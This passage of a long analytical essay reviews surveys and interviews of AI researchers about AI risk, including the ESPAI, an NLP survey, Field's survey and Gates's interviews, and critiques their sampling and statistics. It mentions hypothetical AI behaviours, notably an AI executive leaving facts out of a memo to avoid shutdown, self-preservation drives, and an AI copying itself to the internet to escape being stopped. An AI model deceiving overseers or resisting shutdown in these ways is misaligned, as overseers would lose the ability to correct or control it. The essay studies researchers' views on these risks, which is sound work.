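The survey's organisers advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and wrote personally to some of the most published authors, whereas the ESPAI's organisers drew a sample and invited the people in it. Thirty-seven percent of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. People in the United States made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members. A random sample of this size would have a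 margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is larger.

Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. The table shows the four statements about AGI and major risks, and one about scaling (using more data and computing power).

| Statement, in paraphrase | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how AGI might develop, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
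| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

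The shares leave out people who felt they didn't know enough, called the question ill-posed or preferred not to answer. These people were always fewer than a fifth of respondents.

Michael and colleagues left AGI (artificial general intelligence) undefined and asked respondents to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74 percent saw recent models as steps towards it, compared with 37 percent of those who didn't think it should be a priority. These answers don't show when respondents expected AGI, or whether they expected it at all.

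Twenty-three percent of respondents thought change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible but disagreed that AGI should be a priority.

The statement about catastrophe drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something milder than "all-out nuclear war". Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and the use. Respondents also imagined different events. Some thought it ridiculous that anyone would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, while others thought that an error by an AI system used as a minor indicator could be disastrous during an international crisis. Such an accident could happen without the system having a wrong objective or trying to gain power, so the 36 percent who agreed with the statement do not necessarily accept the middle steps of the AI risk argument.

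"Plausible" is also vague, and Michael and colleagues note that it can mean anything from "possible" to "likely". In the 2023 ESPAI, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the NLP researchers took "plausible" to mean about a 10 percent chance, the two surveys roughly agree, although they covered different events and sampled different people.

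Many of those who found a catastrophe plausible were still optimistic. Eighty-seven percent of respondents expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall. Of these optimists, 32 percent thought an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 percent of the pessimists. Women (46 percent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 percent) were also more likely than average to find a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be pessimistic because technology has already harmed them disproportionately.

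When respondents guessed their colleagues' views, they underestimated agreement about revolutionary change by 16 percentage points and overestimated belief in scaling by 30. Their guesses about AGI were very accurate, but this is weak evidence that they knew what their colleagues thought, because people who have no idea tend to guess about 50 percent, which would have been close to the truth for both statements. The guess about catastrophe is stronger evidence because it was well below 50 percent and almost exactly right. Researchers may have avoided talking about AI safety in public, as Hendrycks and Woodside described, but these respondents knew that a sizeable minority of their colleagues took catastrophe seriously.

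### Field's nine statements

The statements about AGI and catastrophe concern the beginning and end of the AI risk argument, while Field's statements cover more of the middle. Field based them on common objections from Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers.

Field e-mailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimates the response rate at 10 percent. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students in machine learning and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and which Field was taking part in.

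Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed, followed by the average rating in each group. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
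| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
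| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

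The 77 percent in the last row comes from Field's results table. The abstract of the paper gives 78 percent.

Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey, so the shares have a margin of error of around 10 percentage points. The 51 percent for self-preservation could easily be 42 or 60 percent among the people Field tried to reach, and that range doesn't account for the 90 percent who did not respond.

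The groups are also smaller than they appear. A chart in the paper lists 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers, but it also shows the safety researchers splitting 25 to 75 percent between two answers, which is possible with eight people but not with 10. In the table above, every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7 rounded, for example), and every average for industry is a whole number of fourteenths. The averages therefore almost certainly come from seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry.

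The statement about turning AI off is useful because the ESPAI has no separate question about containment. It says "always", so a respondent who expected the off switch to work nine times out of ten should have disagreed. If respondents took the word literally, 35 percent agreement is high. None of the nine statements is directly about whether it is hard to give an AI system the right objective.

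Academics and safety researchers were 0.36 points apart on self-preservation and 1.64 points apart on turning AI off. These gaps are rough because there were so few safety researchers. The academics were nearly as ready as the safety researchers to believe that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, but they were much less sure that people would be unable to switch it off.

ESPAI respondents seemed more doubtful about power-seeking than Field's respondents, but they were judging systems in 2043. Field's statement has no date and applies only to "sufficiently advanced" AI. It also combines self-preservation with control, and some of Field's respondents may have accepted only the claim about self-preservation.

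### Overstated risks that still deserve concern

Forty-three percent said catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent of them agreed with both statements, even though the two seem to conflict.

The two answers are consistent, because the first statement is about what other people claim and the second is about what researchers should do. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent. A researcher who puts it at 3 percent should say that Yampolskiy overstates the risk, and can still think that a 3 percent chance deserves a lot of attention.

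Respondents may also have had different risks in mind for the two statements. The statement about overstated risks mentions "advanced AI", but the one about researchers' concern does not. Someone who thinks the danger of rogue AI is exaggerated but worries about autonomous weapons could agree with both. A general tendency to agree with statements would also increase the overlap.

The 77 percent is weak evidence that researchers expect a catastrophe, because respondents could agree that researchers "should be concerned" without specifying how concerned they should be or what they should give up to work on the problem.

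### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field concludes that AI experts fall into two groups. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to believe that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and tends to believe that AI systems will develop self-preservation drives and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

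To find these groups, Field calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of statements were correlated. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who agree more with one statement tend to agree more with the other, negative if they tend to agree less, and zero if there is no such tendency. Field then drew a network, connecting two statements if their correlation was statistically significant and r was at least 0.25 or at most −0.25.

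The beliefs were also related to how soon respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon, but not as fast as possible, rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average. The average was 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI, but they made up only 7 percent of the sample, or about six people.

The network shows which *statements* go together, and that doesn't mean that *people* divide into two camps. Suppose half of all respondents agree with each of two statements, and the correlation between the answers is 0.25:

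| | Agree with the second | Disagree with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the first | 31% | 19% |
| Disagree with the first | 19% | 31% |

This correlation is strong enough to appear as a line in Field's network, but 38 percent of people still accept one statement and reject the other. With no correlation, the figure would be 50 percent.

Field's own results show many mixed views. At least a fifth of respondents agreed both that risks are overstated (a statement in the "tool" cluster) and that researchers should be concerned (a statement in the "agent" cluster).

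Michael and colleagues looked for clusters among the NLP researchers with principal component analysis, which finds combinations of answers that tend to rise and fall together. The combination that explained the most variation was enthusiasm or doubt about large-scale models, but it explained only 11.7 percent. They warn against dividing researchers into a few opposing camps, because people within each camp would still disagree about a great deal. Their questions covered many more subjects than Field's, so a single division was bound to explain less, but the warning also applies to Field's two groups. "Tool" and "agent" are useful names for two sets of beliefs. The beliefs within each set often go together, but many researchers hold some from both.

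### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with four terms from AI safety research and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows how many had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
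| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

Twenty-one percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract misreports this as the share who "had heard of" the term. That share must be higher, because 37 percent said they knew at least a little about it and others had heard of it but knew nothing more.

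Field found that people who knew the safety terms were less likely to hold "tool" beliefs. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

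The correlations between familiarity and belief are weak, although Field calls the relationship strong in the conclusion. None is stronger than 0.30. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that risks are overstated is −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers (r² = 0.05). The correlations are close to zero for the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety terms. This fits poorly with Field's explanation, under which the third of respondents who barely knew the term should have been noticeably less concerned than those who knew it well.

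The few safety researchers could have produced much of what remains. They are bound to know the terms, and their ratings were far from everyone else's. The published correlations and significance levels imply that about 80 people answered both questions in a typical pair. The seven safety researchers rated the statement about overstated risks about 1.44 standard deviations lower than the other respondents did. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how spread out answers are.) Suppose they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on familiarity, and that familiarity and belief were completely unrelated among the other 73 people. The correlation in the whole sample would still be about −0.17, most of the −0.23 that Field found:

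7/80 × 73/80 × 1.5 × (−1.44) ≈ −0.17

The same problem affects the comparison for scalable oversight. Twenty-three percent of respondents, about 20 people, knew this term well or fairly well, and 15 percent of them, or three people, agreed that people can always turn AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average answer of 1.29 is too low to include a single "agree". If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23 percent. That is closer to the 41 percent among people who didn't know the term, and with only 13 people the remaining difference could easily be chance.

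Recruitment makes this worse, because people apply for a fellowship in AI safety when they are already worried about AI, and the fellowship then teaches them the vocabulary. Including several fellows produces some link between familiarity and concern even if there is none among other researchers. The obvious check is to repeat the analysis without them.

Even a strong correlation among ordinary researchers wouldn't show that reading about instrumental convergence makes people worry, because people who worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Field asked about familiarity and belief in the same survey, so we can't tell from the answers which came first. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern about AI comes from ignorance of how it works.

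Respondents may know an idea without knowing the term for it. "Empirical risk minimization" means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. That is roughly what most machine learning researchers do every day, yet 43 percent of these experts had at most heard of the term. Many of those who didn't know "instrumental convergence" may also have met the argument under another name. At least 14 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with that term but agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge.

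### The experiment with four readings

An experiment can separate cause and effect better than a correlation can. If researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, showing them the arguments should make them more concerned. Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random:

- *Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, whose warning about misaligned objectives ESPAI respondents also read.
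- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a well-known warning about technology that deals mostly with technologies other than AI.
- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which describes a dramatic scenario set in the near future.
- A *WIRED* article by Will Knight about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It doesn't mention AGI or existential risk, so it served as the comparison.

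Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but both changes could be due to chance. The four readings had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, but it did not clearly change their minds.

Field thinks the small changes support the idea that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. This fits poorly with the suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information. If they did, Russell's argument should have changed their views more than an article that never mentions the risk.

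The experiment was too small to be strong evidence against either idea, though. With 87 people left, about 22 did each reading. If the standard deviation of people's changes was 0.8 points, each group's average change has a margin of error of about 0.33 points. Academics and safety researchers were 1.7 points apart on whether risks are overstated. Closing a sixth of that gap, or about 0.28 points, would be impressive for five minutes' reading, but this experiment would probably have missed it.

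The design also made small changes likely. People who have just rated nine statements may repeat their answers a few minutes later to be consistent. Some respondents already knew the arguments, and reading a short extract is a poor substitute for knowing a field's literature. The 24 people who dropped out before the last third of the survey may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

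## Why researchers reject a step: interviews and written answers

The statements that AI experts rated in 2025 came from objections raised in earlier interviews. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, took 97 AI researchers through the argument for AI risk one step at a time. The researchers answered in their own words, so the transcripts show why people reject a step as well as how many do.

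About three quarters of the researchers thought that AI able to do any human job would arrive eventually. Fewer accepted the next two steps of the argument. Fifty-eight percent agreed that such systems would not do exactly what their designers intended and that this would be dangerous, and 60 percent agreed that the systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid shutdown. Researchers who objected to either step most often predicted that developers would prevent the problem.

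### How the interviews worked

Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML and found the other five through recommendations, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Those five had thought about alignment more than usual, as Gates noted in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. In a talk on 86 of the interviews, Gates (2022) said the invitation e-mail left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample.

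Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. It began with the benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like in 50 years, which most people had never thought about. Then came the three core questions:

- **General AI.** Will AI ever have the mental abilities to replace all current jobs, including those of a chief executive or a scientist, and if so, when?
- **Alignment.** Imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Do you accept the argument that a very intelligent system will end up pursuing something other than what its designers meant, and that this is dangerous?
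- **Shutdown.** The same AI needs human approval for its big plans and has to explain them in a one-page memo. It notices that some facts would make people shut it off, so it leaves them out. What do you think of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and that this is dangerous?

A coder who had not done the interviews later tagged most of the replies, with some help and corrections from Gates. An interviewee could receive opposite tags on the same question.

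| Step | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI will come | 73 (78%) | 30 (32%) | 94 |
| The alignment argument is valid | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) | 95 |
| The shutdown argument is valid | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) | 91 |

The shares in each row add up to more than 100 percent because some people gave mixed answers or changed their minds. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the alignment argument, and at least 15 did the same with the shutdown argument. The analysis counts these people as accepting the argument in question. If they were counted as rejecting it instead, at most 39 percent would count as accepting the alignment argument and at most 44 percent the shutdown argument.

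### The objections at each step

Twenty-one of the 97 interviewees (22 percent) consistently said that general AI would never come. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Gates also heard that human biology or creativity is special, that a general AI would need a body, and that people would first have to understand the brain. Some researchers doubted this first step because they accepted some of the later ones. They thought people would notice the danger and stop the research in time.

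Expecting general AI did not mean expecting it soon. Of the 73 people who thought it would come, 32 percent gave a date within 50 years and 40 percent a date between 50 and 200 years away. (Some gave more than one answer.)

The common objections to the alignment argument were that the normal course of AI development would solve the problem, that humans have alignment problems too, that testing would catch faults before release, that developers would not choose such an objective, and that alignment does not have to be perfect. People mostly objected to the shutdown argument by saying that developers would not design the objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system.

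Many of these objections belong to a different step of the five-step chain from the one that prompted them:

| Objection | Raised against | Step it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress isn't leading to general AI | General AI | Very capable AI arrives |
| Normal development will solve the problem | Alignment | Objectives are hard to get right |
| Developers won't choose such an objective | Alignment, shutdown | Objectives are hard to get right |
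| Testing will catch faults before release | Alignment | People fail to contain the system |
| Humans or other AI systems will keep watch | Shutdown | People fail to contain the system |
| Humans have alignment problems too | Alignment | The result is catastrophic |
| Perfect alignment isn't needed | Alignment | The result is catastrophic |

Most of the researchers who called the shutdown argument invalid expected the objective to be right or the oversight to work. Only a few disputed that a system with a wrong objective would resist correction, for instance by saying that AI won't become conscious, but the argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

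The wording encouraged researchers to mix these steps, because both arguments end with the claim that "this is dangerous". A researcher who was sure that AI systems would misread their designers' intentions, but also sure that testing would catch the mistakes, had to call the alignment argument invalid.

Gates told the audience that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about shutdown than about the earlier questions. The final coding doesn't support this, since researchers accepted the alignment and shutdown arguments at about the same rate. The talk left out 11 of the 97 interviews, but even if all 11 of those researchers had accepted the shutdown argument, 55 percent of the others would have accepted it too. Perhaps researchers who eventually accepted the shutdown argument argued harder first, and the coding rule doesn't record that.

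### Following one person through the steps

Gates asked the same people about alignment and shutdown, so the interviews show how many of them accepted both arguments. Of the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44 percent accepted both arguments. The share among people in industry was slightly lower. If the ESPAI had instead asked one random group about alignment and another about shutdown, and 58 and 60 percent had accepted the arguments, the share of researchers who accept both could be anything from 18 to 58 percent.

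If the two answers were independent, about 35 percent of researchers would have accepted both arguments (0.58 × 0.60). The actual share was higher, so researchers who accept one argument are somewhat more likely to accept the other, but around three in ten seem to have accepted exactly one.

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, calls the belief that general AI will come "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. This is slightly overstated, since people can judge how a machine would behave without expecting anyone to build it. The correlation between this belief and accepting the alignment argument was 0.28. Given how many people held each view, this implies that about two thirds of those who expected general AI accepted the argument, as did about one third of those who didn't expect it.

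Unfamiliarity with the literature on AI safety can explain only a small part of the disagreement among the researchers interviewed. Of these researchers, 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument were new to the term. The argument was accepted by a little more than half of the people who were new to the term and a little under two thirds of the others.

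Accepting the alignment argument did not make people much keener to work on the problem. Among the 50 people with answers to both questions, 32 percent of those who accepted it were doing alignment research or might be interested in it, compared with 31 percent of those who rejected it. Gates tended to skip this question with people who had rejected the earlier steps, so the sceptics who answered were probably more open than most. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, were not at the forefront of such research, or would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems. ESPAI respondents may have had the same reasons for calling Russell's problem important without rating it as more valuable to work on than other problems.

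### An interviewer who argues back

Gates belonged to the alignment community and debated with the researchers. When people said they could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates often replied that a system as clever as a human would foresee this and might copy itself to the internet. Gates pointed out to people who thought machines could never match human creativity that evolution had produced humans without an engineer.

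Nine of the 30 researchers who said that general AI would never come also gave a date for it in the same interview. Gates checked four of these cases, and in all four the person had said "never" before giving a date. Five to six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up e-mail said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This was true of 45 percent of those who had accepted the alignment argument and about 60 percent of the rest.

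The answers about shutdown therefore come from people who had already spent about half an hour discussing AI risk with someone worried about it. Some will have been persuaded, and others may have agreed out of politeness. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates writes that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee strongly affects how openly they talk, and that coming across as friendly probably helped. A survey respondent who reads the same argument alone has less reason to be agreeable.

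The coding is another source of error. The coder knew what the study was about, nobody checked all of the tags, and the work required a lot of judgement. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), for example, a computational neuroscientist doubted that current methods would lead to general AI but "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, mainly because no society or company could settle on what the objective should be, which is a political difficulty rather than the technical one Gates had described.

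On shutdown, the neuroscientist said that everything depended on the objective, and that it seemed ridiculous to have a robot chief executive maximise profit when it could maximise people's happiness. The neuroscientist added that simple objectives have "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems. One coder could reasonably tag this answer as a rejection, because nobody should choose such an objective, and another could tag it as agreement, because a bad objective would lead to what the argument predicts.

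### Written answers about misunderstandings

The ESPAI also included a question about how much people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 10.7 percent of respondents blamed misunderstandings "almost entirely", and 44 percent "to a large extent".

Of the 118 people who answered the question in 2016, 74 also described the misunderstandings they thought most important. AI Impacts sorted their answers into categories, often placing one answer in several, for a total of 102 entries. The table groups those categories by the part of the argument each one challenges.

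| Part of the argument | What people get wrong, according to respondents | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives | They underestimate the distance to human-level AI (13) or to general, open-ended abilities (9), or otherwise overestimate current AI (10) | 32 |
| Progress becomes explosive | They expect sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Objectives are hard to get right | No category | 0 |
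| AI seeks power or resists correction | They think AI will control us or be in conflict with us (11), be human-like or sentient (6), or go outside its programming (5) | 22 |
| The result is very bad | They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| No particular step | Fiction (7) or poor reporting (5) influences them, they confuse intelligence with something else (4), or they are ignorant of AI in other ways (4) | 20 |
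| Concern is too low | They underestimate social risks (2) or overestimate the distance to strong AI (2) | 4 |
| Other | | 12 |

Doubts about capability and timing form the largest group, with 32 entries. One answer could fall into several categories, so these entries may come from as few as 13 people, and the 22 entries about power and conflict may come from as few as 11.

One row is empty because none of the ESPAI categories covers the objection that people exaggerate how hard it is to give a machine the right objective. Gates heard that objection often, but only after presenting the alignment argument and asking for a response. The ESPAI respondents wrote down whatever came to mind when they thought of public fears, and few members of the public worried about badly specified objectives in 2016.

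For the same reason, some of these answers do not address the argument that researchers such as Russell make. A system that pursues a faulty objective is following its programming exactly, and Russell explicitly sets consciousness aside. A respondent could complain about people who expect sentient robots to rebel and still agree with all of Russell's passage. The 11 entries about control and conflict are harder to interpret because they could refer either to films or to instrumental convergence.

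### Objections about what AI can do

The objections about capability can be tested against later progress, and several have held up poorly. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* said in March 2022 that AI tools broke down outside the narrow uses they were built for. By late 2026 a single system could write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long office tasks. The 2016 complaint that people underestimate the distance to general, open-ended abilities is now much weaker for work done on a computer. The claim that machines lack the creativity for original work is also much weaker, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have settled famous open problems.

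Other objections about AI's capabilities still hold in part. Robots can't yet do most of what human bodies do, so people who thought that general AI would need a body have not been proved wrong. AI also can't yet do the mental work of every current job, which was the standard in Gates's question.

Researchers who doubt a capability can usually say what would change their minds. Milestones of this kind came up in 22 of the 25 interviews Field and colleagues held on automating AI research. Coding ability came up eight times, and one professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Concrete demonstrations, such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of a new algorithm, came up five times.

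More capable AI does not refute the expectation that testing or oversight will work, because that is a prediction about developers. It may make the prediction harder to defend, since a more capable system is better at hiding faults from its testers. But the researchers who told Gates that they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems now have some to examine. In 2022 Gates conceded that no system at the time had shown an incentive to avoid shutdown or gain resources, and the cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions were published after that.

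## Who answered, and how far the answers can be trusted

Most AI researchers invited to take a survey don't respond. The ESPAI had a response rate of 21 percent in 2016, 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. The NLP survey, Field's survey and O'Donovan's all had response rates of 10 percent or less. If people who worry about AI are more likely to take such surveys, the results will exaggerate how worried researchers are.

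The ESPAI's organisers have a good reply to this objection, but they wrote it to defend the extinction figure, and only part of it applies to the premise questions. Wording is a separate problem, because small changes to it have moved the survey's forecasts by decades. Respondents also expected AI to take more than 20 years to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it took about three. That error matters for premise answers that depend on when powerful AI arrives, but has little bearing on the others.

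### How much bias a low response rate allows

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, and 54 percent of respondents said that Russell's argument points at a very important problem or at one of the most important in the field. Among everyone AI Impacts reached, the share who hold this view could therefore be anywhere from about 8 percent, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 93 percent, if all of them did. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how strongly people's opinions affected their decision to take part.

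Suppose researchers who hold a certain view are k times as likely to respond as researchers who don't. Then:

odds of the view among all researchers = odds among respondents ÷ k

The table applies this to three results from 2023.

| Answer | Respondents | If k = 1.5 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument points at a very important problem, or higher | 54% | 44% | 37% | 28% |
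| At least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| The argument for explosive progress is likely or quite likely to be correct | 29% | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Readers disagreed about the size of this effect in the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. One, who had run surveys, thought unconcerned researchers may never have opened this one, and noted that some leading medical journals reject surveys with response rates below 60 percent. Another replied that even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, correcting for this would only halve their share, and that such a large difference was implausible because the invitation didn't mention risk. The largest differences in response rate that AI Impacts had measured between demographic groups were about 1.5 times, and this reader expected opinion to have an effect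 of similar size.

A value near 1.5 seems more believable than 3, but even that would reduce the share who rated Russell's problem very important from a majority to a large minority.

If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the survey would overstate agreement with the AI risk argument and understate doubt about it. At least half of respondents thought it unlikely that any leading AI system would seek power by 2043, and that doubt would be even more common in the field as a whole.

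### The organisers' reply

Katja Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She first argues that few people could have known they were signing up for questions about AI risk. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders. Payment raises the response rate, as a small trial before the main survey confirmed, and it gives people who aren't interested in the subject a reason to take part.

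Her second point is that hardly anyone left once they had started answering. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 percent reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. If questions about catastrophe put sceptics off, more of them should have left on reaching those questions. About 15 percent of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first came up on the third.

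Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they feel strongly about it. These respondents' median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

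She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined the survey say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research.

The invitation was not completely neutral, because it linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations. Grace had varied the affiliations and logos in 2022 and found no clear pattern in the response rates, but she was also changing other parts of the invitation at the time, so this was not a careful experiment.

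A better test, which Grace suggests, would be to pay some people much more than $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's. Large differences would suggest that reluctant researchers hold different views. The critic in the comments proposed paying a smaller sample $100 each to raise the response rate. Grace replied that she had tried $100 before and that, if anything, fewer people responded.

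### How far the reply covers the premise questions

The vague invitation and the payment reduce the risk of selection bias in answers to the premise questions as well as the extinction questions, because people decided whether to take part before they were assigned any questions. The low drop-out rate in 2023 also reduces this risk. Drop-out is a greater concern for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues.

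In that year, 58 percent of respondents rated Russell's problem very important or higher. If everyone who dropped out did so before reaching this question, and none of them would have given that rating, the share would fall to 42 percent, still slightly above the 39 percent of 2016. The same assumptions would lower the 2023 figure only from 54 to 51 percent.

Grace's check on people who had thought little about the subject does not cover the premise questions. AI Impacts has not published that group's answers to them, though its anonymised data would make the comparison possible. The median extinction estimate is also unusually stable, because so many people answer exactly 5 percent. Grace calculates that it would still be 5 percent even if the least worried respondents had dropped out or skipped the question. Many of the premise results, by contrast, are shares close to half, so a small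 bias could change which side has the majority.

People who have thought little about AI's impacts may also differ more on the premises than on extinction. Anyone can guess a small probability of disaster, but some of these respondents will have first read Russell's argument in the survey.

One published table on respondents' prior thought about these impacts is best ignored. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of the 621 who had thought little. Together, that is about 1,000 people. But only 38 percent of all 2,704 respondents, or slightly more than 1,000, gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Almost none of the remaining 970 or so could then have done so, which is hard to believe. Another table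 gives a median of 5 percent for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10 percent. The journal version repeats both tables.

Grace's defence also has a drawback, because the fewer respondents had a special interest in the subject, the more of the answers are first reactions. Only 7.6 percent had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. A reader who defended the survey in the comments on AI Impacts' announcement called this lack of thought a much larger complication than non-response.

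Non-response is less of a problem for the trends. The share of respondents who rated current work on Russell's problem as less valuable than other work fell from 63 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2022. Non-response alone could explain that fall only if the response rate of people with this view, relative to everyone else's, had dropped by a factor of about two and a half. The invitations did not change in a way that would explain such a drop.

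### Which groups took part less often

To see what kinds of people were missing from the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They also compared the opinions of several groups of respondents.

| Group | Participation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median probability of extinction as academics (5%) |
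| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of everyone |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier and gave extinction a median of 10% |

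These gaps in participation probably had little effect on the results. If women made up 10 percent of respondents, for example, they made up about 15 percent of non-respondents. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points on a question, correcting for women's lower response rate would change the result by only about one point. The shortage of researchers from Asia would, if anything, make the survey understate concern about extinction.

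Seniority made little difference either, though people who had spent longer in their field were slightly less worried. Among those with at least 20 years' experience, 48 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

However, the comparisons of opinion between groups cover the date of HLMI, its long-run impact and the probability of extinction. Nobody has published comparisons for the premise questions, where the groups may differ more. One sign of this is the split between company researchers and academics in Field and colleagues' interviews. Demographic checks also can't detect selection by opinion within a group. For example, two professors with the same number of citations may disagree about AI risk, and perhaps only the worried one opens the survey.

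### The gap between tasks and occupations

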